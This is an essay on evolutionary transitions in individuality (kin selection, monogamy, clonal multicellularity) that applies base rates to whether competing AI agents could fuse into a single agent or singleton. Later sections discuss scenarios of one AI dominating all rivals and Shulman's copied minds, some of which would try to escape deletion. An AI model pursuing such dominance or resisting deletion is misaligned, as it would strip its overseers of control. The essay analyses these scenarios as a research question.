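West and colleagues list five requirements for a group to become an individual: cooperation, division of labour, communication, mutual dependence, and so little conflict that the group acts as a single organism. For cooperation, the group must achieve something its members can't achieve alone. The benefit must also go back to the cooperators or to relatives who share their genes, because otherwise cheats outbreed everyone else.

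Division of labour is more productive when effort brings accelerating returns. Suppose two cells each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. If output is the square of effort, cells that split their effort equally each produce 0.25 on each task, for a total of 0.5 per task, while two specialists produce 1 per task. If output is the square root of effort, the generalists produce about 1.4 per task and the specialists still produce 1. Specialisation is especially useful for some cyanobacteria because the oxygen from photosynthesis destroys the enzyme that fixes nitrogen.

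Signals can coordinate this work only if they are mostly honest. West and colleagues cite experiments on bacteria that use signal molecules to time the release of useful substances. Selection favoured the signalling when relatedness was high and worked against it when relatedness was low.

Members of a group usually become dependent on each other when they specialise so far that they lose their other abilities. In higher termites, for example, the queen can't feed her own young and the workers can't reproduce. West and colleagues write that there is almost no research on why members lose such abilities, so biologists understand why groups cooperate much better than they understand why members become inseparable.

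The ability to recognise and favour closer relatives matters little for transitions within species. It is useful only in groups where relatedness varies, and that variation hinders a transition. Policing, in which members stop each other from cheating, also matters little, because it tends to stall part-way as each increase brings less benefit than the last. The main exception is the policing of workers' egg-laying in some bees, ants and wasps.

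### Hamilton's rule and the number of fathers

W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. The condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *r* is the relatedness between them. A gene for helping a full sibling, with *r* of 0.5, therefore spreads only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses.

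A young ant, bee or wasp that could either breed or stay at home has a slightly different choice. She can raise her own offspring or her mother's, so each side of the rule needs its own relatedness:

relatedness to siblings × *b* > relatedness to own offspring × *c*

Her relatedness to her own offspring is 0.5. If her mother mated with one male, it is 0.75 to her sisters and 0.25 to her brothers, so with equal numbers of each the average is

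(0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5.

A sibling then contributes exactly as much to her genetic success as a son or daughter does, so natural selection favors helping as soon as it produces slightly more than one extra sibling for each offspring she gives up.

Now suppose that her mother mated with two males who fathered equal numbers of daughters. Half of her sisters are full sisters at 0.75 and half are half-sisters at 0.25, which averages 0.5. Her brothers have no father, so they stay at 0.25. The overall average is

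(0.5 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375,

and helping pays only if

*b* / *c* > 0.5 / 0.375 ≈ 1.33.

If two males father equal shares of a mother's young, selection favors a daughter staying to help only if she can raise over a third more young at home than she could raise alone. With *n* equal fathers, the threshold is 2*n* / (*n* + 1) times as many young, which is 1.5 for three fathers and approaches 2 as *n* grows. Termites have ordinary inheritance, with relatedness of 0.5 between full siblings and 0.25 between half-siblings, but the thresholds are the same.

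This reasoning underlies the biologist Jacobus Boomsma's monogamy hypothesis. In *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* (2009), he argues that relatedness cancels out of Hamilton's rule when parents mate for life. Helping can then evolve even if its advantage is tiny, provided that advantage lasts throughout the helpers' lives.

When a female's mother has mated with two males, helping at the nest must raise a third more young than breeding alone to be her better choice. Even this small requirement can matter, because the ability to breed will disappear only if helping is the better choice nearly all the time. For example, if helping raises 50 per cent more young than breeding alone in good years and 10 per cent more in bad ones, a female whose mother mated once does best to help in both. With two fathers, she does best to help in good years and leave in bad ones, so selection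 keeps her able to breed. Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group formation, relatedness, and the evolution of multicellularity*, argue that this flexibility can stall a transition. West and colleagues conclude that a larger benefit can't simply make up for lower relatedness. It can make helping worthwhile, but the members still have different interests.

In ants, bees and wasps, some conflict remains even when the queen mates with only one male, because workers can often still have sons. A worker's relatedness is then 0.5 to her own sons and 0.375 to her sisters' sons, but only 0.25 to her brothers, so she does better if the colony raises any worker's sons rather than the queen's. If queens later evolve to mate with several males, a worker's average relatedness to her sisters' sons drops to 0.25 with two fathers and about 0.21 with three. With more than two fathers, she does better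 to destroy other workers' eggs and let the queen's sons live. Honeybee workers do this so efficiently that selection now favours workers that don't try to breed. Multiple mating can therefore reduce conflict once a worker caste has evolved, even though single mating helps the caste evolve.

### How the first queens mated

If the monogamy hypothesis is right, eusocial insects should descend from females that mated once. Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, using mating records for 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants. The species came from eight of the nine lineages in which they thought eusociality had arisen, with the allodapine bees left out for lack of data. They placed the records on a family tree and inferred the most likely mating habit of each lineage's ancestor.

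Single mating was ancestral in all eight lineages. The estimated probability that single mating was not the ancestral state ranged from less than 0.01 per cent in one group of wasps to 4.3 per cent in the group that includes paper wasps and yellowjackets. Queens that effectively mate with more than two males, as all honeybee queens do, appeared only in lineages whose workers had already lost the ability to mate and take over as full breeders. Colonies with several queens breeding at once also seem to have come later, though the ancestral state was unclear in one group of sweat bees.

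Hughes and colleagues admit that their data can't show whether single mating came before eusociality or arose with it. A more serious problem, which Edward O. Wilson raised in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, is that the study lacked comparison data on many lineages that never became eusocial. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* argues that if most ancestral species in the group mated once anyway, as seems to be the case, it is no surprise that the ancestors of the eusocial ones did too. The same method would find that all eight lineages had haplodiploid ancestors, because the whole order is haplodiploid.

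The objection is easy to put into numbers. If half of all solitary ancestors had mated once, the chance that eight random lineages all did so would be

0.5^8 ≈ 0.4 per cent.

If 90 per cent of them had, it would be

0.9^8 ≈ 43 per cent.

Eight out of eight is therefore strong evidence in the first case but almost none in the second. The finding about when multiple mating evolved holds up better because it compares eusocial species with one another, but it isn't decisive either. Wilson thought that multiple mating in eusocial insects had causes unrelated to kinship, and genetic variety does make honeybee colonies more resistant to disease.

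### Cause or consequence?

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010), in *The evolution of eusociality*, argued that close kinship is a consequence of eusociality, not its cause. A colony grows when offspring stay in the nest, so its members will be relatives whether or not kinship was why they stayed. In their view, the cause is a nest that is worth defending, takes a lot of work to build and is close to food. All surviving groups of species with simple eusocial colonies, from sweat bees to naked mole-rats, have such nests. Nowak and colleagues also point out that a huge number of species are haplodiploid or reproduce clonally but never became eusocial.

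In *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, 137 biologists (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011) replied that the theory built on Hamilton's rule explains why eusociality evolved only in monogamous lineages and why it goes with long care of the young and defence of a shared resource. Much of the dispute was over whether Hamilton's way of accounting for selection is fully general, which makes little difference to a count of transitions. In *Nowak et al. reply*, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2011) conceded that monogamy may matter and said they had not argued that relatedness is unimportant.

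Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson's 2010 model couldn't show whether helping depends on relatedness, because its helpers always lived with their own mothers. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, changed that assumption by moving some offspring to random nests before they either stayed to help or left. The more offspring they moved, the more useful helpers had to be for helping to spread. When all offspring were placed at random, which made relatedness zero, helping failed to spread even if it raised the queen's birth rate 1,000-fold.

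The same study also found a conflict between a queen and her helpers. Helping evolved under much broader conditions when the mother's genes controlled whether her brood stayed. Lower relatedness made it easier still, because a queen gains from the labour of other females' daughters even though they don't gain from working for her.

Nowak and Allen (2015) objected in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant* that these models described hypothetical situations unrelated to how eusociality evolved. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) replied in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* that if relatedness is high and constant, other factors will decide which species become eusocial, and that Hamilton's rule already implies this.

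That seems the right way to reconcile the two sides. Many close families never formed colonies, which shows that kinship isn't enough. To show that it is unnecessary, someone would have to find a lifelong worker caste that evolved among weakly related animals. West and colleagues know of no such case among species whose females mate with several males.

Theoretical models disagree about whether monogamy favours the evolution of helping. In the simulations in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation* (Nonacs, 2011), helping often spread faster when females mated with several males, because a brood with several fathers was more likely to include at least one helper. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* (Davies and Gardner, 2018) revisited another analysis, which had found no consistent effect of monogamy. That analysis had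 assumed that genes make workers either completely sterile or not sterile at all. When Davies and Gardner allowed partial sterility, they found that monogamy promotes the evolution of sterile workers.

Di Pietro, Oliveira and Wenseleers (2025) built such a model from data on real wasps in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*. Early in the season, they removed none, a quarter or half of the new workers from each of 20 nests of one paper wasp species. In the 12 colonies that survived to breed, the final number of young rose faster than the share of daughters that stayed, because early workers help to raise more workers. In the model, helping could spread even if a helper was no better at raising young than a solitary mother. At the measured rate of reproduction, however, it spread only if queens mated once. With two or three mates, it needed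 a higher rate. Twelve colonies of one species are a small basis for a general claim, but the result suggests that many species need monogamy in practice for helping to spread, even if helping could in principle spread without it.

A 2024 simulation modeled another route, in which mothers underfeed some of their young and the small ones stay to work. In *Eusocial workers must evolve before maternal control*, da Silva (2024) points out that a mother who underfeeds her young just produces poor breeders unless small offspring already tend to stay and help. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, adds that his hypothesis was only ever about lifelong castes, and that mothers may well manipulate helpers who can still breed. A claim about lifelong castes is easier to defend than one about all eusocial animals, and it is the relevant one for superorganisms.

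### Why cheats spread in slime moulds

The cellular equivalent of lifetime monogamy is a body that grows from one cell. Its cells are genetically identical apart from new mutations, so relatedness is 1. Such a group is called clonal. An aggregative group forms when separate cells gather, as slime mould cells do, and may contain several unrelated lineages.

Grosberg and Strathmann explain why a single-cell stage is a good defence against cheats. A mutant cell that stops cooperating may multiply inside the body where it arose. But if it gets into an egg or spore, every cell in the next body descends from it, so there are no cooperators to exploit. In groups that form when separate cells come together, the cheat's descendants meet new cooperators each time a group forms.

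A simple model shows how large the difference is. Suppose that 10 per cent of cells are cheats, that a cheat leaves twice as many spores as a cooperator in the same group, and that a group with no cooperators leaves none. If every group is a large random mixture, all groups have the same composition and only the contest inside them matters. The ratio of cheats to cooperators then doubles each generation:

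start: 1 to 9, or 10 per cent cheats

after one generation: 2 to 9, or 18 per cent

after ten generations: 1,024 to 9, or 99 per cent.

If every group instead grows from one cell, a tenth of the groups consist entirely of cheats. Those groups leave no spores, so the cheats are gone after one generation. New mutations will keep producing a few more cheats, but they can't build up over many generations.

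Other features of a body can reinforce this protection. Plant cells have rigid walls, so a mutant cell can't move to where the plant is making seeds or runners. Animal cells move around much more, and Grosberg and Strathmann suggest that animals may need to go back to a single cell more often for that reason. (Fungi have nuclei that can move along shared threads, and some have special connections between their compartments that may stop selfish nuclei from spreading.)

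Experiments support the argument for slime moulds. In one cited by Fisher, Cornwallis and West, *Dictyostelium discoideum* lost its ability to form fruiting bodies when researchers kept relatedness low. Yet relatedness within a wild fruiting body can be as high as 0.98, much higher than random mixing would produce, and wild slime moulds still live mostly as single cells. Even a little conflict may be enough to prevent a transition. Alternatively, cells that have to feed alone and find each other may need to keep the abilities they use for living alone, whatever their relatedness. Both explanations may be true, and they are hard to separate because the species whose cells gather are the same ones whose cells live apart.

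### Comparing clonal and aggregative lineages

Fisher, Cornwallis and West tested whether the way groups form affects the evolution of obligate multicellularity, using data on 168 multicellular species, 149 of them clonal. Obligate multicellularity had evolved in 9 of the 12 clonal lineages and in none of the 5 aggregative ones. If those nine lineages were distributed at random among the 17, the chance that all nine would be clonal is about 0.9 per cent.

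Clonal species also had about six times as many types of cell and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. They had roughly 100 times as many cells, but this difference could have been due to chance because sizes varied so much and there were so few separate origins.

The 2020 study by Fisher and colleagues drew on the same data, so its similar result does not independently confirm the earlier one. It also compared environments. All eight lineages that became multicellular in water were clonal, compared with two of the six that did so on land. The biologist John Tyler Bonner had suggested a reason in 1998. Water currents carry cells apart unless they stay attached after dividing, while on land a group can form only if cells grow in place or crawl together. The environment may therefore have influenced which lineages became obligately multicellular partly by affecting how their groups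 formed.

Relatedness also explains less about what happens afterwards. Plants and fungi are both clonal in these data, but plants have about ten times as many cell types. Species on land average 25 cell types and those in water 8, and the gap remains after allowing for body size. Size itself has a weak effect. A species with ten times as many cells typically has only about 1.3 times as many cell types.

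### When a group isn't worth having

Even a clonal group with no internal conflict has to do better than single cells. Large size helps mainly by protecting against predators that swallow cells whole, and the earliest fossils of such predators are only about 750 million years old. These predators may have existed long before that, but if they were rare, groups lacked one of their main advantages for much of the history of life.

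Larger size also has disadvantages. Grosberg and Strathmann cite an experiment in which colonies of the green alga *Scenedesmus acutus* grew and photosynthesised as fast as single cells but sank faster, which is a problem for an organism that needs light.

Bodies with sterile cells also reproduce more slowly. A single cell that doubles every day has 1,024 descendants after ten days. Suppose a mutant instead grows into a body of 1,024 cells in that time, and half of them never reproduce. It releases 512 offspring, so it is one doubling behind. After 100 days it is ten doublings behind, and the single cells outnumber its descendants by 1,024 to one. Even if a predator ate half the single cells every ten days and none of the bodies, the mutant's descendants would only keep pace with the single cells.

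Oxygen limits how thick a body without a heart or gills can be, because its inner cells get only the oxygen that diffuses in from outside. The maximum thickness grows with the square root of the oxygen concentration, so at 1 per cent of today's level, a tissue could be about a tenth as thick as it could be now, other things being equal. Grosberg and Strathmann date a burst of animal diversification to 600 to 700 million years ago, when oxygen was rising sharply. The timing fits an oxygen limit on large bodies but doesn't prove one. Low oxygen would have affected threads and thin sheets much less, which may be one reason simple multicellularity is so much older than complex multicellularity.

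For insects, the benefit of cooperating usually comes from the nest. West and colleagues divide eusocial species into those, such as termites and aphids, that gained mainly from defending a resource, and those, such as bees and wasps, that gained mainly from raising young together. In the second group, a helper can finish raising a brood if the mother dies.

### What the conditions do to the base rate

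Transitions are rare across broad groups of life. Complex bodies arose about six times among 119 major groups of eukaryotes, and superorganisms arose about six times among 874 families of insects and their relatives. Transitions are much more common among lineages that meet the conditions for low conflict.

| Class of lineages | Number in which some or all members can't go back to living or breeding alone | Share |
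|---|---|---|
| Multicellular, clonal | 9 of 12 | 75 per cent |
| Multicellular, aggregative | 0 of 5 | 0 per cent |
| Eusocial bees, wasps and ants with single mating in the ancestor | 3 of 8 | 38 per cent |

The first two rows come from Fisher, Cornwallis and West. The last comes from Hughes and colleagues, who found workers that had lost full reproductive ability in only three of the eight lineages they studied: the ants, the group that includes honeybees, and the group that includes yellowjackets.

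The 75 per cent success rate for clonal lineages is almost certainly too high, because biologists easily overlook species that are multicellular only part of the time, and many of these are clonal. If 20 such clonal lineages are missing from the data, the rate falls to 9 of 32, or 28 per cent. The zero rate for aggregative lineages is also uncertain, because it rests on only five cases. If each had a 45 per cent chance of success, all five would still fail about 5 per cent of the time. Even the eight aggregative groups of eukaryotes now known, none of them obligately multicellular, are consistent with a success rate of up to about 31 per cent. There is good evidence that clonal groups do better, but the size of their advantage is very uncertain.

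The insect figure has a different weakness, because it includes only lineages that already had helpers. The rate among all insects that mate once must be far lower, since many solitary species also mate once. It would be most informative to study lineages in which mothers mated once and lived alongside their grown offspring, but nobody has counted how many of those never produced a worker caste.

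The conditions used to define the class also matter. West and colleagues require negligible conflict to call something a transition, so a finding that every transition had negligible conflict would be true by definition. Fisher, Cornwallis and West avoid this circularity by treating dependence as the outcome and the way a group forms as the condition. The two are separate by definition, since an obligate organism that forms by aggregation is conceivable if its cells gather at some point in every life cycle.

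No known condition makes a transition certain. Three of the twelve clonal lineages remained able to live as single cells, and Fisher and colleagues call clonality "necessary, albeit not sufficient" for obligate multicellularity. Aphid females also often reproduce without sex, so sisters can be genetically identical, but Hughes and colleagues list only about 50 eusocial species among the thousands of aphid species.

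## Do the base rates count against the claim that AI agents will fuse?

The base rates count heavily against the claim that all competing AI agents will fuse into one, but very little against the claim that some will. Higher-level individuals have arisen many times, yet none has absorbed or replaced all its rivals. How far this applies to AI agents depends on whether they are more like cells, insects, states or companies.

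### Who expects it

Hardly anyone claims that fusion is inevitable, and the best-known forecast is about something looser than fusion. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. He thinks it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

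Bostrom's historical evidence is a trend in human organisation, not in cells or insects, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and regional alliances. He had already written in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that if this trend continues, its "logical culmination is a singleton". But in the same paper he warns against assuming that evolution will keep producing good results because it has so far. The past results may have been luck, and even a trend that was once inevitable can end. That warning applies to political integration too. The United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

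A singleton also doesn't require fusion. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a singleton, even though its citizens go on pursuing their own goals. AI agents could also fuse into several large, competing minds without forming a singleton.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes closer to the strong claim. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), he suggests that all AI systems that keep improving themselves will arrive at the same design. If intelligence has an upper limit, they will all reach it, then shrink their code to run faster until each has found the smallest program that works. He takes this to imply a singleton. But he calls the idea an intuition and says the systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs reach that limit, or if the systems are built for different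 environments.

Even if he is right about the design, there won't necessarily be one agent. Genetic identity didn't make most aphids eusocial, and two copies of one program can still compete if each acts to raise its own score.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has argued for many years that AIs might merge by choice. *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008) compares them to two corporations that want to cooperate. Merging would spare the corporations some of the bargaining and contract enforcement that trade requires, but make it harder to keep everyone working for the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs than it is to corporations. His *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* says AIs will likely be able to coordinate far more easily than people, for example by combining their goals in one agent. This claim about what AIs will be able to do leaves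 open how many would do it.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge draws on biology most directly. In September 2026 he wrote that AI seems to be setting up another major transition in individuality, in which many minds become parts of a "supermind", much as cells became parts of bodies. But he allows for several superminds, and he names forces that could keep agents separate. Some commenters in online discussions have gone further, saying that any two sufficiently rational AIs would merge at once.

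### The same history, read the other way

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, start from the same evolutionary transitions and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. If AI follows the earlier pattern, they write, it will be "plural, social, and deeply entangled with its forebears". They expect intelligence to grow like a city rather than like "a single meta-mind". Agüera y Arcas also calls the emergence of AI a major evolutionary transition in *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book on intelligence, published by Antikythera.

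They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new social units, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence rose with the size of the social group. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not know how those accounts affected the wider economy.

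Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside current AI. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate debates between different points of view while solving a problem. Nobody trained the models to do this, and these debates partly explain why the models are more accurate on hard problems.

Most of these examples are not transitions in individuality, because the people who used language and writing still had their own children. A debate inside one model doesn't count against fusion, because a single individual can contain very different parts. A human body has liver cells, neurons and many other types of cell, and none of them can leave the body and reproduce on their own.

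Still, the history of life gives their conclusion some support, though for a different reason. Each transition left the world with many individuals, including those that had never joined a larger one.

### From one fused group to one agent

As an argument from biology, the claim that competing AI agents will become one needs something like these steps:

1. Separate units have repeatedly joined into higher-level individuals.
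2. AI agents are similar enough to those units for the past to be a guide.
3. So some AI agents will probably join into a higher-level individual.
4. That individual will absorb or displace every rival.
5. So competing AI agents will end up as one.

The evidence for repeated joining is good, at least for multicellular bodies and insect colonies. If AI agents are similar enough to cells or insects, it is also reasonable to expect that some of them will fuse, even if fusion is rare. Suppose there are 100 independent groups of AI agents, and each has a 5 per cent chance of fusing internally. The chance that at least one does so is

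1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4 per cent.

On average, though, only five of the 100 groups would fuse. Because the groups are independent, learning that one had fused would not change our estimate for the other 99. Even if all 100 fused, they would form 100 separate individuals.

To get from 100 individuals to one takes 99 further mergers or defeats. If each of these had a 95 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all 99 would be

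0.95^99 ≈ 0.6 per cent.

Each step would need about a 99.3 per cent chance of success to give even odds of ending with a single agent. Later steps would be easier for a leader that grew with every victory, so the real odds could be much better. But that argument is about how power accumulates, and the number of times cells formed bodies is not evidence for or against it.

The groups also may not be independent, because many AI agents run on the same few models, just as related lineages inherited the same sticky, signalling cells. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that fusion is easy for every group and a 95 per cent chance that it is impossible for all of them. Each group's chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one fuses drops from 99.4 per cent to 5 per cent. Seeing one group fuse would then be strong evidence that the rest will too, though that would still leave 100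 separate individuals.

The number of groups that could fuse may be enormous. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power available for AI, after allowing for better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, so ten billion copies of an AI could run for every one that can run today. If ten million independent groups each had a one-in-a-million chance of fusing, we would expect about ten to fuse. The paper also lists large collectives of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, but a collective could be superintelligent without its members giving up their own goals.

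Someone would also have to decide what counts as fusing. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) asks when it makes sense to treat a group of agents as a single agent, and warns that simple AI systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals that no member has. That group could be dangerous even if every member could still leave and work alone. By West and colleagues' test of dependence, such a group would be closer to a slime mould than to an animal. A count of super-agents could therefore be much higher than a count of transitions.

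### Absorbing or displacing every rival

No individual organism is known to have absorbed or displaced all the others on the planet. The closest case is the eukaryotic cell, because every animal, plant and fungus descends from one merger. But that cell's descendants have competed with each other ever since, and bacteria are still everywhere. Living things spread mainly by reproducing, and most offspring become separate individuals with interests of their own, so when one kind of organism succeeds, the number of competitors usually grows.

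The genetic code became nearly universal, perhaps because organisms with a different code had trouble spreading. This resembles one of Bostrom's possible singletons, a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another, so that everyone else gains by adopting it. He adds that such a code would count as a singleton only if it were detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of a whole society. The genetic code does not coordinate the behaviour of the organisms that share it, some of which eat others.

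The case for a single winner therefore needs other support. Palladium's *god hates singletons* (2023) sets out the usual assumptions: powerful agents can dominate weaker ones up to the limits of technology and organisation, so imbalances of power grow. With advanced enough technology, one power should then dominate the world, although that power could be a group of agents that had assembled into one.

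Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, asks what it would take for one AI to pull ahead like this. Its lead over the nearest rival must be much longer than the time it takes to double its own capabilities. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and every AI doubles its capabilities at the same pace. Its advantage over its nearest rival is then

doubling every six months: 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4 times

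doubling every week: 2^13 ≈ 8,000 times.

In the first case, two rivals close behind the leader could together outweigh it, if strengths add up. In the second, it would take about 8,000 of them. Millidge leans towards slower growth, partly because training a new model now takes three to six months. He also thinks improvements bring diminishing returns, although he admits there is little direct evidence.

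His other reason to doubt a single winner comes from multiplayer strategy games, where the strongest player rarely wins simply by growing because the others join forces to stop it. These games often settle into two evenly matched blocs. He calls the conditions for a singleton "quite constraining" and expects a fairly stable group of several powerful AIs. He acknowledges that games exaggerate this effect because players can communicate instantly and care mostly about winning.

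In his September essay, Millidge added a biological version of the same argument. When one kind of organism becomes very common, others evolve to exploit or resist it, and its advantage shrinks. Stronger competition can make the resulting mix of organisms more stable. The argument would fail if intelligence helped in every situation, because the most intelligent agent could then copy any strategy that a less intelligent one used. But some strategies depend on position. People obey the president because of the office, so they would not obey a cleverer person who copied everything the president does.

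Coalitions might also lead to a singleton instead of preventing one. Bostrom points out that human alliances shift, but advanced agents might be able to commit themselves permanently and prove it to each other. If one such alliance won, it would in effect be a singleton. Its members could still have different goals, so even this route doesn't require them to fuse.

*The polarity problem* models the contest directly, based on how long an AI needs to develop an attack, how long the defender needs to develop a defence, and how far behind the defender is. None of these quantities comes from a count of past transitions. If the models gave good reason to expect a single winner, the fact that no animal ever took over the planet would be a poor objection.

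### One success may be enough

The best reply to the argument from rarity is that one success can matter more than many failures. Land plants, for example, came from a single multicellular lineage and now outweigh all other life. If one fused group of AI agents spread like that, it wouldn't matter much that 99 others had never fused. But the group would have to stay one agent as it spread, which no lineage of plants or animals ever did.

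Similar reasoning applies to countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI probably could, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A country could also outgrow the rest by seizing unclaimed resources, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. Outgrowing other countries is still a weaker result than absorbing them.

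An event with a low rate can also become almost certain given enough time. If a singleton has a one in 1,000 chance of forming each year and can never break up, the chance that one exists passes 50 per cent after about 700 years and 99 per cent after about 4,600. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be permanently stable if surveillance and similar technologies let it prevent every internal challenge.

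The result depends almost entirely on that stability. If each singleton also had a 1 per cent chance per year of breaking up, there would be one only

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9 per cent

of the time in the long run. The chance of forming one could fall over time, too. If it were 10 per cent in the first century and halved in each century after that, the chance of a singleton ever forming would be only about 19 per cent. Space travel might have this effect. By Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth wouldn't be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Millidge thinks that an AI with a long enough head start in a distant region would be very hard to dislodge.

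No one knows how to convert a rate per million years into a rate for AI. The known origins of multicellularity in eukaryotes average about one every 36 million years for the whole planet, or about 13 billion generations of a microbe that divides once a day. Thirteen billion AI generations would take about 400 years if a generation is the second it might take to copy a program, but about 6.6 billion years if it is the six months it takes to train a new model.

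Even that comparison leaves out population size, and generations may not be the right unit. The rate also varies within biology, since algae in a small laboratory culture became multicellular in under a year. Bostrom writes that for minds that can copy themselves almost instantly, the "long run" of evolution "may actually be quite short". The slowness of past transitions is therefore weak evidence that AI agents will fuse slowly.

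### Cells, insects, states or companies?

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate a probability. In this debate, Bostrom uses states, Dai uses corporations, Evans and colleagues use human societies, and Millidge uses both cells and players of strategy games. The table shows how much the estimate depends on this choice.

| AI agents compared with | Outcome | How often it happened |
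|---|---|---|
| Multicellular lineages whose cells stay together after dividing | Cells can no longer live alone | 9 of 12 |
| Multicellular lineages whose cells gather from separate places | Cells can no longer live alone | 0 of 5 |
| Major groups of eukaryotes | Complex bodies | 6 origins among 119 groups |
| Families of insects and their close relatives | Superorganisms | 6 origins among 874 families |
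| Bacteria that hosts pass on to their offspring | Organelles | 4 known, out of an unknown number |
| States | One government for the whole world | Never |
| Companies | One company that runs the whole economy | Never |

The figures in the rows range from zero to 75 per cent, but the rows measure different things. The biological rows count new individuals, while the last two show whether one unit replaced all the others. That never happened in any of the biological cases.

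Copies of one AI model are most like cells that stay together after dividing, which have the highest transition rate. Systems built separately by rival companies are more like unrelated cells or different species. The claim is about agents that now compete, so the rows with lower rates usually fit it better. But the fit is loose, because copies of one model can also work for competing users.

States are a natural comparison for AI agents that can plan and sign treaties, and they give mixed evidence. Bostrom is right that the largest political units have become much bigger than a band of hunter-gatherers, but none has ever covered the whole world. Millidge suggests that early empires failed mainly because they couldn't hold together, and that since about the 17th or 18th century coalitions of rival powers have been the main obstacle. If so, the low base rate has had two causes, and removing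 one wouldn't remove the other.

The low base rate among companies may not apply to AI agents. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, accepts that companies usually grow to a certain size and stop, but thinks this is because the work of coordinating people grows faster than their number. If every worker were an AI loyal to the same boss, most of that work would disappear and a company could grow much larger.

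*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* suggests that a country might put copies of one AI in charge of its whole economy and outcompete countries that didn't. This is a fair way to argue, because a base rate is only a starting point and should be adjusted when its cause changes. But in Dai's example, one AI grows by copying itself and beats its rivals rather than fusing with them.

The figure also depends on the unit that someone counts. No individual has ever taken over a planet, as far as anyone knows, but Earth is the only inhabited planet that anyone has observed. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate a chance from very few trials, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results. For one planet without a takeover, that gives

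(0 + 1) / (1 + 2) ≈ 33 per cent

for the next planet. If each of the 3.8 billion years since life appeared is a separate trial, the same rule gives a chance of about one in 3.8 billion per year. The first figure comes almost entirely from the imaginary trials, and the second treats a year in a world of bacteria as a fair test of what AI might do in a year.

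## Are AI agents more likely to fuse than cells or insects were?

Copies of one AI model could probably fuse more easily than cells or insects did, because the people who run them can give them all the same goal and decide which of them continue. Systems from rival developers would have to merge by agreement, and nobody has shown that they could. Groups of AI agents also don't yet reproduce and compete as wholes, unlike the groups of cells and insects that became bodies and colonies.

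### Copies that would die for one another

The fullest argument that copied minds would form something like an insect colony comes from Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He was writing about emulations, which are programs that imitate a particular human brain, and not about language models. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for aims they all share. (Biologists use the word more strictly, for colonies with a lifelong worker caste.)

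Such a group could save a worker's state when it was most alert, start a copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also test different teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the copies that learned best. Copies might come to want different things as their experiences diverged, but the group could prevent this by deleting each one after a limited time and starting again from the saved state.

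An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape deletion, but Shulman expects that some wouldn't mind being deleted. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Other emulations might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

Competition would then drive out ordinary emulations. If copying is cheap, wages fall until they barely cover the rent of the computer that runs a worker. Suppose an ordinary emulation earns 100 a day and its computer rents for 100 a day. A group whose members each earn 110 can bid the rent up to 105, which ordinary emulations can't pay.

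Shulman makes a good case that copies could keep conflict low. But his superorganism would fail West and colleagues' test of dependence, because every copy is complete and could rebuild the whole group by itself, as a single snowflake yeast cell can. His argument also implies that there would be several competing superorganisms rather than one, unless they find a way to cooperate.

### Same weights, different goals

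All copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, much as the cells of a body share the same genes. The copies therefore look like a clonal group, the kind of group in which transitions have been most common.

Relatedness aligns the interests of a body's cells because helping the body reproduce passes on the genes they share. The same mechanism doesn't align AI copies, because their goals depend on their training and instructions rather than on what would spread their weights, and two copies can receive opposite instructions.

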